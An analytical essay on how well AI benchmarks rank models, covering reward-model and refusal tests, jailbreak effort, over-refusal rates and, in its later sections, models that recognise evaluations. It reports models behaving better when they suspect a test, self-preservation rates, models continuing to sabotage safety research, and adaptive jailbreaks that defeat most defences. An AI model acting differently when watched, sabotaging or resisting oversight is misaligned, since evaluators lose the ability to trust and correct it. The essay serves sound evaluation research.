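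Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, checked their benchmark against two uses. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes several answers (16 here) and the reward model picks one. Over 113 reward models, the benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the picked answers. In PPO, a reinforcement-learning method, the language model practises producing answers that the reward model scores highly. They ran PPO with 17 reward models, starting from a language model that averaged 54.1 on nine tasks:

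| Reward models | Benchmark score | Language model after PPO |
|---|---|---|
| 3 poor ones, matched to the language model | 6.1 to 41.4 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| 9 decent ones, matched to the language model | 49.8 to 68.5 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| 5 mismatched ones | 65.8 to 72.6 | 54.5 to 58.5 |

A reward model is matched if it was built from a model in the same family as the language model and trained on the same kind of prompts. Across the 12 matched models, the published figures give a correlation of 0.88 between benchmark score and PPO result. Across the nine decent ones, the correlation is −0.26, with an interval from −0.79 to 0.49.

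Range restriction doesn't explain this well. The nine have about 31% of the spread of the 12, so the formula predicts a correlation of about 0.50, just outside the interval. The raw results are more persuasive evidence that the relationship is steep among bad reward models and flat among the rest. A straight line through all 12 models predicts that the nine will differ by about 5.5 points after PPO, but they differ by 1.2. The reward model with the lowest benchmark score of the nine, 49.8, produced a language model that scored 60.2, slightly above the group's average.

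The 0.88 also depends on reward models that nobody would use. The researchers deliberately trained these on flipped preferences, so they learned to favour the worse answer.

The flat part may reflect the outcome more than the benchmark. If PPO in this set-up can't raise the language model's score much above 60, decent reward models will all have about the same effect, leaving no real differences for any benchmark to predict. Malik and colleagues also reported the best checkpoint from a variety of training settings, which probably narrowed the differences further. A developer in this position loses little by picking any of the nine and should choose on cost.

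Picking the highest scorer of all 17 for PPO would have been a mistake. The three top scorers, all mismatched models built on Llama, gave the three best results in best-of-N sampling, but PPO with them improved the language model by only 0.4 to 2.3 points. The benchmark was therefore a good guide to best-of-N results but a bad guide to PPO results. Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the recipe of a top reward model within their own set-up instead of downloading the model.

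Even the best-of-N result is less certain among the stronger models. The correlation with best-of-N quality is 0.71 across the nine decent matched models, but it drops to 0.35 without the weakest of them.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that, as reward models improved, the top models' scores on an older benchmark, RewardBench, came to correlate negatively with the results of training. One possible cause is that developers had tuned their models to the benchmark. Malik and colleagues suggest the same explanation for their finding that scores on the old and new benchmarks agreed less for other developers' reward models than for their own, which they had not tuned to either benchmark.

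### Language models that are close in rank

There is little direct evidence on how well evaluations rank the strongest language models, because few studies have both an outside measure and enough strong models. *Lost in Benchmarks?* has both, and its full pool of items ranked seven strong models in an order that agreed with human voters' ranking little better than chance.

A more recent example, *RehearsalBench* (2026), has a much better headline figure. It tests whether AI can predict the effects of changing a company, and its ranking of 12 models has a rank correlation of 0.92 with their ranking on real changes. The same five models led both lists, but Claude Sonnet came second on the benchmark and fifth on the real changes. That drop alone means the rank correlation among the top five can't be higher than 0.4. The paper explains that the models ranked fourth to eighth on real changes had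 nearly equal scores, so tiny differences reordered them. Leaving out two changes at US banks also lowers the overall correlation from 0.92 to 0.73.

*RehearsalBench* was still a better guide than general-purpose substitutes. Ranking the models by price put 67% of pairs in the right order, and ranking them by LMArena, a leaderboard based on people's votes between two answers, put 60% in the right order. A specific test can be the best one available even if it doesn't rank the top systems reliably.

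Benchmarks that measure different things agree even less. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026), a study of conversations in European languages, compared its order of five models with four other rankings:

| Compared with | τ | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.60 | 8 of 10 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 0.40 | 7 of 10 |
| HLE (expert exam questions) | 0.20 | 6 of 10 |
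| BrowseComp (finding facts on the web) | 0.00 | 5 of 10 |

With five models, only perfect agreement or perfect reversal would be significant at the 5% level, so the paper rightly calls these values descriptive. They still fit the expectation that rankings agree better when the tasks are more alike.

Low agreement can also come from the form of the questions. *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* (2026) rewrote existing test items, for example by lengthening or translating them, and re-ranked text-embedding models, which turn text into numbers so that software can compare meanings. The average τ between the old and new rankings was 0.555 on English data, so about 22% of pairs of models changed order. Rankings from repeated runs of the same rewriting agreed more closely, so random variation in the rewriting wasn't the main cause.

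Some of this disagreement seems to be removable. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) examined two sets of maths problems, GSM8K and MathQA, on which the same models ranked differently. It gave each model a short round of reinforcement learning on the task before the test, using a method that needs no separate training set. The two rankings then agreed much more closely, and rankings that already agreed continued to do so. Probably some models had practised a task's format more than others, and the extra training evened this out. For a buyer who will use a model without such training, though, the original ranking may be the relevant one.

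Agreement also depends on how far apart two models are in performance. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) used results from hundreds of models to test when a small selection of a benchmark's items ranks two models in the same order as the full benchmark. Agreement was higher for larger gaps. The full benchmark is a weak outside measure because the small one is drawn from it and shares any faults in its items. But reporting the smallest gap that meets a chosen standard of agreement is good practice, and it works equally well when the outside measure is human ratings.

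### Rankings that survived a re-test

The best evidence that rankings can be trusted comes from image recognition. In the ImageNet test, a program must choose the right label for a photograph from 1,000 options, and for years researchers tuned their models to the same test images. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) collected new images in a similar way and re-tested the models. In one version of the new test, the top 13 models all scored 0.5 to 1.0 percentage points lower, but none moved more than one place in the ranking.

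Those 13 models scored between 94.6% and 96.2%, a range of 1.6 points. Only four of their 78 pairs changed order, and in each of those four the original scores had differed by 0.1 points or less. So a narrow range at the top of a scale doesn't by itself make a ranking unreliable.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) notes that a model's accuracy on ImageNet is a poor guide to its accuracy on other image tests, because absolute scores depend heavily on how each test's images were chosen. But models that do better on ImageNet also tend to do better on other tests. The paper cites Salaudeen and Hardt, who argue that stable rankings are enough to justify using such a benchmark to track engineering progress. The argument is strong for that purpose, because an engineer comparing a new method with an old one needs to know which one ranks higher, not what the absolute scores mean.

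In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) had people relabel the test images, allowing several correct labels per image. Each extra point on the old labels went with 0.86 points on the new ones for the weaker half of their models, but only 0.51 for the stronger half. The relationship was close to a straight line in both halves, so the old scores still helped to rank the models, but a lead among strong models was only about half as large on the new labels.

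Part of the gain on the old labels came from learning the labellers' habits. A photograph of a desktop computer usually also shows a monitor and a keyboard, but the old labels accepted only one answer. For that category, a model that picked at random among the correct objects would have matched the old label about 30% of the time, while two of the leading models matched it 71% of the time.

### Why some rankings survive

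The ImageNet re-test and the BLEU study differ mainly in how closely the test tracks the outside measure. The new ImageNet test repeated the same task with similar images, and a gap of 0.2 points was enough to predict the order among the top 13 models. The BLEU study compared a count of shared word sequences with human ratings of translations, which are a different kind of measurement, and even a gap of 3 to 5 BLEU points was often not enough to predict the order. A re-test on fresh items can therefore show that developers haven't over-tuned to the old ones, but it can't show that the task is the right one or that the ranking will hold for a different use.

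The mix of systems being compared also matters. According to Mathur and colleagues, BLEU's agreement with human judgments on English–German varied from year to year although the metric hardly changed. They suggest that agreement was low for much of 2006 to 2012 because strong systems built on hand-written rules tended to get low BLEU scores. The mismatched reward models are a similar case. A test that ranks similar systems well may fail when a new kind of system is added, which is most likely with the newest models.

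Tuning to the test has affected rankings more in some fields than in others. Years of work on ImageNet changed how much a lead meant far more than they changed the order of the systems, perhaps because every group was tuning to the same images in much the same way. In translation, systems that choose their outputs with a quality metric can gain an advantage that changes the order. Before relying on a ranking, the tester should ask whether some of the developers used the test, or something very like it, as a training target.

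When there are too few strong systems to check separately, the tester can estimate the scatter from the wider field. This means fitting a line over all systems except the outliers and finding how large a gap in test score has usually been enough for the outside measure to put two systems in the same order. Top systems closer together than that count as tied. A larger gap may still not reflect a real difference, because the method assumes that the relationship stays linear at the top, which was false for reward models trained with PPO.

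## Refusal tests and red-team suites

A refusal test gives a model a list of requests it should decline. Policy experts write the requests for each area the developer forbids, such as weapons or fraud, and a grader (often another language model with written criteria) reads the answers. The result is the harmless response rate, the share of requests for which the model gives no harmful help. A red-team suite adds attempts to get around the refusal.

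A few dozen prompts from either kind of test can expose a model that has lost its safety training. A score near 100% means only that the model declined nearly all the requests on one list, worded in one way, as judged by one grader.

### What a clean sheet rules out

If a model's true failure rate is p, it gets through n independent prompts without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that still has a 5% chance of producing a clean sheet is

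p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. No failures in 300 prompts leaves a rate of up to 1% possible, which would mean 10,000 harmful answers for every million harmful requests. A single failure in the 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%.

The limit assumes that the prompts are independent. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic ran the same prompts in six languages. Doing this with 300 prompts would give 1,800 answers and an apparent limit of 0.17%, but if a model treats every translation of a request alike, the real limit is still 1%. The limit also assumes an accurate grader, and one that recognises only half of the harmful answers doubles it to 2%.

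The limit on the failure rate also applies only to prompts like those in the test. It would apply to real use if the prompts were a random sample of real harmful requests, but results from a handwritten list apply only to the kinds of request its writers thought of. They don't limit the failure rate in long conversations, or against someone who rewords a request until it works.

### One suite, two configurations

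Anthropic's September 2026 system card reports a refusal test covering 16 policy areas in seven languages. Every model was tested through the API, the interface that other companies' software uses. Most were also tested with the set-up of claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer site, which includes a system prompt (standing instructions given to the model before the conversation) containing safety advice.

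| Model | Harmless on claude.ai | Harmless through the API, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | not available there | 97.09% (± 0.20) |
| Fable 5 | 99.54% (± 0.07) | 96.94% (± 0.21) |
| Sonnet 5 | 99.20% (± 0.07) | 96.67% (± 0.15) |
| Opus 5 | 98.54% (± 0.14) | 96.34% (± 0.16) |
| Fable 5.1 | 99.53% (± 0.08) | 94.67% (± 0.73) |

Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 is 2.27 points behind Fable 5. Even if the ± figures are single standard errors, which is the least favourable reading, the gap is three times its standard error. On claude.ai the gap is 0.01 points, about a tenth of its standard error. The suite therefore separates the two models without a system prompt but not on claude.ai.

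The system prompt cut Fable 5.1's failure rate from 5.33% to 0.47%, a factor of 11, and Fable 5's from 3.06% to 0.46%, a factor of nearly 7. It cut Opus 5's by a factor of only 2.5. As a result, Fable 5.1 moved from last place to a tie for first, and Opus 5 fell to last on claude.ai, with about three times as many failures as either Fable model. The claude.ai version of the test can still distinguish Opus 5 from the two Fable models, which it cannot rank against each other.

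For a user of claude.ai, the tie is fairly good evidence that the two Fable models handle direct requests about equally well. The likely difference on prompts of this kind is at most about 0.2 points. A company that builds on the API and writes no safety instructions of its own should look at the other column. (Fable 5.1 is no longer the newest version, as Anthropic released its successor in November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).)

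The 94.67% is weaker evidence about actual harm than it seems, because Anthropic deliberately grades this test conservatively to see a wider variety of possible failures. Most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 came from questions about illegal drugs. Typically, Fable 5.1 refused the explicit request and then gave practical detail meant to reduce harm. Many of these answers actively discouraged drug use, but the grader still counted them as failures because of the detail. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the system card, calls the model a little worse on single requests but "basically fine".

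Strict grading leaves more room for strong models' scores to differ, which helps in finding regressions. But under strict grading, part of the 2.27-point gap may reflect how much harm-reduction advice a model volunteers, and people who work with drug users might prefer the lower-scoring model. Someone has to read the failures before treating the gap as a difference in safety.

### How the test ran out of room before

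In November 2025, Opus 4.5 scored 99.78% on an earlier version of the suite, and Opus 4.1 scored 99.14%. Opus 4.5 failed about a quarter as often, a statistically significant difference, so the test could still rank the two models. But Opus 4.5 was only 0.22 points from a perfect score, and Anthropic described its single-request tests as "nearing saturation" and planned harder ones.

The 99.78% can't be compared with the 94.67% from September 2026. Anthropic changed the prompts and added a language in between, and no model appears in both tables. The five-point drop could come entirely from the changes to the test.

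Anthropic introduced the harder prompts with Opus 4.6 in February 2026. It generated 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless requests by machine for each of 14 policy areas, 140,000 in all, compared with 6,000 handwritten prompts in the standard set. It then reworded the harmful requests to make the intent less explicit, and gave the harmless ones elaborate justifications or an academic framing.

| Model | Harmless response rate, harder prompts | Harmless requests refused, harder prompts | Harmless requests refused, November 2025 test |
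|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.18% | 0.04% | not yet released |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99.28% | 0.83% | 0.23% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.62% | 6.01% | 0.10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.40% | 8.50% | 0.05% |

The new prompts barely separated the models on harmful requests. Opus 4.5 beat Opus 4.6 by 0.10 percentage points, which was statistically significant only because the sample was so large, and Anthropic found no meaningful difference in safety when it read the answers. Nearly all of the gap came from runs in which the models reasoned at length before answering (99.42% against 99.25%). Without that reasoning, they were 0.02 points apart.

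The reworded harmless requests distinguished the older models much better. Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest refusal rate of the three on the November test and the highest on the harder one. It tended to treat a long justification as a sign of bad faith, which the short, plain questions in the November test had never triggered. Opus 4.6, however, already scored at the ceiling on the harder test the day that test was released.

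### Longer conversations

Tests with several turns still separate models more widely than single requests do. In Anthropic's version, policy experts specify a persona, a goal and tactics, and a language model plays the user and tries to steer the conversation towards harm. Anthropic ran 93 such cases ten times each for Opus 4.5. In conversations about deadly weapons, Opus 4.5 failed 5% of the time (± 4) and Opus 4.1 failed 22% (± 8). On violent extremism, the failure rates were 0% and 13%. The same two models were only 0.64 points apart on single requests.

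The suite for Fable 5.1 adds 16 scenarios about influence operations, in which the harmful purpose emerges gradually from ordinary-looking work such as editing copy or sorting posts. Under the new criteria, partial help towards a harmful result counts as a failure. Anthropic found the underlying model comparable overall with Mythos 5, but worse on surveillance, biological weapons and violent extremism. Reviewers noticed that it sometimes helped before it was clear what the user wanted, or relaxed a limit it had already set. A test with one request and one answer can't detect the second fault.

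These suites are small, however. Sixteen scenarios with ten conversations each give 160 results. At a pass rate of 90%, the standard error would be 2.4 points if the results were independent, but closer to 7.5 points if conversations from the same scenario mostly succeed or fail together. Each risk area also has its own grading rubric, so a model that scores 95% in one area and 85% in another isn't necessarily safer in the first.

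### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

A fixed set of attacks becomes less useful as a test once developers have it, even if nobody cheats. Developers train the model on failures that resemble the set, or tune a classifier (a separate program that flags harmful exchanges) to catch them, and the attacks' success rate drops towards zero. Only some of that improvement carries over to new attacks, and developers can't work out how much from the score on the old set.

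Real attackers choose their method after seeing the defence. A suite's average success rate over a fixed list of attacks describes someone who tries each attack once. If each attempt has an independent 0.1% chance of success, the suite's average will be about 0.1%, but someone who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Attackers who learn from each failure will usually do better.

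*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-tested 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. These were mainly research defences and the attackers had ample resources, so the figure shouldn't be applied to a commercial product with several layers of protection. But the result does show that a near-zero success rate for old attacks is, by itself, weak evidence that a defence will stop new ones.

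Anthropic uses both methods to test its cybersecurity safeguards. Fable 5.1's classifiers reached the ceiling on a fixed collection of harmful requests, so that test can no longer show improvement. In the adaptive test, a language model without safety training plays the attacker. It can call the protected model up to 400 times and learns when it is blocked, and a program then checks whether it achieved its goal. Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5 in this test.

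Adaptive scores are hard to compare over time because a drop in robustness could mean a weaker model or a better attacker. Anthropic had removed two broken tasks, added seven and upgraded a grader since its previous report, so it rightly re-ran the three older models as well as the new one. A table is unreliable if it compares a new model's adaptive score with an old model's score from an earlier attacker.

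Even a human red team's result depends on what counts as a break. Trajectory Labs, an outside testing firm, spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1, sent more than 6,500 requests and reported 11 candidate breaks. Anthropic reviewed them, classed one as permitted defensive work, and found that the other ten consisted of requests its policy allows. Four of those ten ended in a working exploit, but only with the help of a second, less capable model. The number of breaks is therefore 11, 10, 4 or 0, depending on the rule, and Anthropic's rule gives 0. I would want to see all four counts, because a real attacker could also use a second model.

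### Hours to a break

Testers can avoid the ceiling by measuring how much effort a jailbreak takes instead of whether it succeeds. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives the time its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak, a method that gets a model to answer a wide range of forbidden requests about as accurately as an unprotected model would. The institute has found one in every system it has tested, so a pass-or-fail test would rate them all the same. But for two leading models released six months apart, its experts needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier model and more than 7 hours in the later one.

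In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the same work, Davies (2025) reports that one model took about 5 hours to break for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Recent models from different companies took from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A single safety score for a model would average over the differences between kinds of request, and a buyer worried about fraud would learn little from how long the model took to break for biological misuse.

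Davies calls expert time a "pretty rough metric", and a simple calculation supports that. Suppose an expert is equally likely to find a break in any minute of searching. If two systems are equally hard to break, one search will still take at least r times as long as the other with probability 2/(1 + r). For the 42-fold gap between 10 minutes and 7 hours, the probability is just under 5%. For the tenfold gap between 30 minutes and 5 hours, it is 18%, so one search per system would be weak evidence that the system that took longer to break is more secure. Real searches don't follow this pattern exactly, and the 10-minute break used a publicly known attack. Having several teams search separately would make the comparison much more reliable.

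The rule of three also applies to time. Finding no universal jailbreak in 74 hours of searching is compatible with an average of one every 25 hours (74 divided by 3) for testers of the same skill. That figure can't be compared directly with the institute's 7 hours, because the testers, the subject and the tasks were all different.

### Severity, and the cost of refusing

A count of failures gives a slightly too detailed answer the same weight as a usable weapon design. Anthropic's scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks rates each one by how far it takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much human effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could find it. A critical jailbreak would be severe on all four measures.

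Such a scale can separate two models with the same number of jailbreaks. But Anthropic has found no critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1, Fable 5 or Opus 5, so all three tie in the top category. Readers can compare them only on milder jailbreaks, and only if the developer publishes the number at each level.

A model that refuses everything has a perfect harmless response rate, so a refusal score needs an over-refusal score beside it, the share of harmless requests that the model declines. On claude.ai, the September 2026 results were:

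| Model | Harmful requests it helped with | Harmless requests it refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.47% | 0.34% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.46% | 0.59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.80% | 1.54% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.46% | 0.47% |

The second column separates the two Fable models that tie in the first. Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 cannot be ranked until somebody decides how to weigh the two errors against each other. In a million requests on sensitive topics, of which 1,000 are harmful, choosing Sonnet 5 over Opus 5 would prevent about 7 harmful answers and cause about 10,700 extra refusals of harmless questions. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad the 7 answers are, so the decision also requires the severity scale.

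Both scores can also miss most of the refusals that users encounter. Without a system prompt, Fable 5 refused 0.01% of the harmless requests in Anthropic's test. But *Claude's Benchmark Problems* says that Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions, and that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long agent work. These figures are compatible because Anthropic ran its tests without the product's extra safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says these safeguards trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes catch harmless requests.

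In August 2026 Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). Researchers will have noticed the change at once, but a test of the model alone could not have detected it. Anyone choosing a product needs refusal and over-refusal rates for the whole system, measured on work like their own.

### Grades instead of ranks

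AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, deals with small differences by not reporting them. Version 1.0, from December 2024, covers 12 categories of hazard and uses 12,000 hidden prompts for official results. Each system gets one of five grades, mostly by comparison with a reference built from openly available models:

| Grade | Share of answers that break the rules |
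|---|---|
| Excellent | below 0.1% |
| Very good | less than half the reference's share |
| Good | between half and 1.5 times the reference's share |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times the reference's share |
| Poor | more than 3 times the reference's share |

Grades suit a buyer who wants to know whether a system clears a line, and they discourage companies from advertising a lead of 0.05 points. But they can hide measurable differences between systems and separate systems that the test can't distinguish. If the reference breaks the rules in 1% of its answers, systems at 0.6% and 1.4% both get "good", although 12,000 prompts are easily enough to tell them apart. Systems at 0.49% and 0.51% get different grades, even though distinguishing them would take far more than 12,000 prompts.

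The top grade has a fixed threshold of at most 11 violations in 12,000 answers. A system with a true violation rate of exactly 0.1% would meet it a little less than half the time. All systems that meet the threshold receive the same grade, which is appropriate for a scheme meant to certify systems rather than rank them.

### Safety scores that follow capability

A safety test can clearly separate strong models and still measure something other than safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked how closely safety benchmarks follow general ability. They combined dozens of models' results on ordinary capability tests into one score, which captured about three quarters of the variation between models, and correlated that score with results on each safety benchmark.

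Many of the correlations with capability were high, including about 0.8 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions. Two measures of calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, gave very different results. The Brier score, which also rewards being right, correlated with capability at more than 0.9, while a measure of calibration error alone correlated at about 0.2. A developer using the Brier score could therefore report "better calibration" after only training a more capable model. The paper's term for presenting capability gains as safety progress is "safetywashing".

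A safety gain can be real even when it correlates highly with capability. If a more capable model repeats fewer falsehoods, its users are better off, whatever the cause. This correlation matters more for deciding what to fund or whom to credit, since progress that comes with capability would probably have happened anyway. The correlation may also arise because companies that can afford to train the strongest models can afford more safety work too.

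Range restriction also limits the finding. By the range-restriction formula, a correlation of 0.8 across all models drops to 0.26 among leading models with a fifth of the spread. Capability may therefore explain most of the difference between weak and strong models on such a test, but little of the difference between the best two.

Robustness to attack seems much less correlated with capability. The UK AI Security Institute compared models' robustness in a public attack competition with their scores on the science test GPQA and found an R² of 0.097, so capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation. Davies attributes the large improvements to targeted investment by companies, such as separate classifiers and extra training. Robustness is therefore a better candidate than TruthfulQA for measuring safety work, though this kind of score also depends most on who is attacking.

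A simple check is to plot safety scores against capability scores for all the models, fit a line, and see how far each model lies from it. A model well above the line has probably had effective safety work. If a model scores high on both but lies on the line, its safety score is not evidence of such work.

### Estimating failures too rare to see

When a test produces no failures, a tester can draw more requests from the area where failures are most likely. Suppose that 2% of requests are in a risky area where a model fails 5% of the time, and that it fails 0.01% of the time elsewhere. In 2,000 random requests, it will fail about twice. If the tester draws 1,000 of the 2,000 from the risky area, the model will fail about 50 times on those, enough to distinguish it from a model that fails half as often.

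To estimate the overall failure rate, the tester weights each area's result by its share of real requests. The risky area contributes 0.10 percentage points, give or take 0.014. The other 1,000 prompts will probably produce no failures, but by the rule of three, the rate in the supposedly safe area could still be as high as 0.3%, which would put the overall rate around 0.4%. Concentrating prompts in the risky area lets the tester compare two models much more precisely, but it doesn't give a stronger guarantee, because it leaves fewer prompts for areas where nobody expected trouble.

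Another method measures the probability of failure on each prompt instead of recording a yes or no. A model that refuses a request every time in testing might still have a one-in-a-million chance of complying. A tester with access to the model's word probabilities can calculate the chance of a specific harmful answer without having to observe it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) found that the highest such probability in a sample of prompts rises predictably as the sample grows. They used this pattern to forecast failures for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested.

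In a simplified version of the method, each probability is expressed as 10 to the power −d, so d is 6 for one in a million. The method assumes that d for the worst prompt shrinks by a constant factor with every tenfold increase in the number of prompts. If the worst of 1,000 prompts has d = 6, and the tenth worst, which is roughly what the worst of 100 would be, has d = 8, the factor is 6/8 = 0.75. For a million prompts, d is about 6 × 0.75³ = 2.5, so the worst prompt would succeed about once in 340 tries. The forecast is therefore that somebody will probably get the harmful answer, even though the test observed no failures.

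The forecast is sensitive to its inputs. With d = 7 for the tenth-worst prompt instead of 8, the worst of a million would succeed once in about 6,000 tries, and with d = 9, once in about 60. The forecast also assumes that future prompts come from the same source as the tested ones. An attacker who searches for weak points breaks that assumption, so the method suits accidental failures in ordinary use much better than deliberate attacks. It can compare two models that both have perfect refusal scores if the developer gives testers the probabilities and the models don't detect the test and change their behaviour.

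## Behaviour tests that capable models recognise

A test of honesty or obedience relies on the model behaving in the test as it would in use. A weak model usually does. If it lies to users or ignores instructions, it does so in the test as well, and the tester catches it. A capable model may work out that the situation is staged and behave better while it thinks so. A low rate of bad behaviour could then mean either that the model rarely misbehaves or that it rarely misbehaves when it suspects a test.

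### Two models with the same score

Let q be the share of test cases in which a model suspects a test. Let f₁ be its rate of bad behaviour in those cases and f₂ its rate in the others. The tester observes

q × f₁ + (1 − q) × f₂

Suppose two models each go through 1,000 cases, and neither ever misbehaves when it suspects a test:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in which it suspects a test | 200 | 900 |
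| Other cases | 800 | 100 |
| Bad behaviour, all in the other cases | 10 | 10 |
| Observed rate | 1% | 1% |
| Rate when it suspects nothing | 1.25% | 10% |

In real use, if neither suspects a test, model B misbehaves eight times as often.

A model can also appear to behave better because it has become better at recognising tests. If f₂ stays at 10% and a new version suspects that 95% of the cases are tests, up from 50%, the observed rate falls from 5% to 0.5% even though the model acts the same way in use.

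Evaluators can exclude the cases in which a model says it suspects a test, but this helps only if the model usually states its suspicions. If models A and B each state only a third of their suspicions, their rates in the remaining cases are 1.1% and 1.4%, which look almost the same.

A test can also overstate how badly a model would behave in use. If the model takes the scenario for a simulation, it may do something harmful because it expects no consequences.

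### How well models tell tests from real use

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. The models answered up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether the exchange served a real need. Their answers were scored by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, and within each commercial family, the newest model scored highest.

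Small differences on this measure mean little. A set of questions chosen for one model lowered another's score by up to 0.08, which is more than the spread among the four open models, all of which scored between 0.78 and 0.81. Li and colleagues treat their figures as an upper limit on what models notice without being asked. That assumes the models answered honestly, which nobody has tested.

Models' unprompted comments are also a poor guide to whether they recognise a test. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) compared the outputs of six open-weight models with what a simple classifier could read from their internal activations. In every model, at least one layer separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7. Yet on 1,000 prompts from an honesty test, at least 93.9% of each model's answers gave no sign of awareness. Prompts that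 looked more test-like internally were hardly more likely to produce a comment about testing (the correlation never reached 0.19). An AUROC of 0.7 at the best of many layers is modest, and some of the separation may reflect other differences between chat messages and benchmark questions. The study is better evidence that models don't state all the awareness they have than that these models knew they were being tested.

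The internal signal of evaluation awareness seems to strengthen with model size. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that it increased as a power law across 15 models ranging from 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters. What models say about being tested may also become less informative. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows.

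### Changing the suspicion and watching the behaviour

Recognising a test matters only if it changes what a model does. Hua et al. (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, trained a model to add type hints (optional labels in Python code) more often in tests than in deployment. To suppress the model's awareness of being tested, they then steered it, which means adding a fixed pattern to its internal activations while it ran. The steered model behaved in tests as it did in deployment. They had extracted the pattern from the model before the extra training, so the method could work even when a tester doesn't know what a model has learned to do in tests.

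Removing mentions of the test from a model's reasoning has much less effect. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams gave models the same habit and resampled the main model's reasoning until no mention of a test could be detected. A 7.0% gap between test and deployment behaviour remained, and the gap in a smaller model was 65.3%.

Telling a model what kind of situation it is in can strongly affect its behaviour, but the wording matters. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model with a trained marker behaviour that appears in tests. Adding a note that the scenario was an evaluation made the marker more frequent, while a note that it was not an evaluation reduced the rate to nearly zero. A note that the model was deployed had much less effect, perhaps because a deployed model can still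 be under evaluation.

Researchers built these models to behave differently in tests, so the experiments show that awareness of being tested can control behaviour, but not that it does so in ordinary models. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) provides evidence from a model without such training, Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B. Steering it towards awareness cut its measured rate of self-preservation from 56.7% to 39.9%, while steering it away left the rate nearly unchanged. Most likely, the unsteered model seldom suspected a test (words suggesting awareness appeared in only 0.8% of its outputs), so the 56.7% was not an underestimate. But the same test would probably underestimate self-preservation in a model that did suspect it was being tested.

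Results on refusals also suggest that the prompt is a better predictor of behaviour than the model's stated reasoning. *Verbalized vs Behavioral Eval-Awareness in Frontier and Frontier-Adjacent Reasoning Models* (Jonnalagadda, 2026) cites work by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff in which inserting or removing test-aware sentences in a model's reasoning had limited effect on its behaviour. In Jonnalagadda's own 32,000 runs on six models, reported in *eval related prompt cues predicted refusal shifts across 32k*, the framing of the prompt predicted changes in refusal more reliably than awareness of being tested stated in the reasoning.

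Models that recognise a test don't always try to look good. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) found that making models more sycophantic also made them better at detecting tests, and argues that in some cases of misbehaviour the model is acting as the researcher seems to want. If so, high failure rates can be misleading as well as low ones.

### Sabotage tests on five Claude models

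In July 2026 Anthropic published the UK AI Security Institute's results for Claude Opus 5 and four earlier models. In one test, each model took over work in which it appeared to have already begun sabotaging AI safety research, and the institute counted how often it actively continued the sabotage. In a separate check, the institute asked the models to tell real deployment data from synthetic copies, a task where guessing gives 50% accuracy.

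| Model | Real data told from copies | Sabotage continued |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 95% | 0.1% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 88% | 13.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 86% | 0.8% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 84% | 1.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72% | 0.8% |

Mythos 5 was second-best at spotting copies but by far the worst at stopping, which suggests that recognition alone does not decide conduct. However, the two columns come from different tasks, and picking out a copy when asked is easier than becoming suspicious during a job.

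How much could silent recognition hide? Since f₁ can't be negative, the rate of bad behaviour in unsuspecting cases is at most

observed rate / (1 − q)

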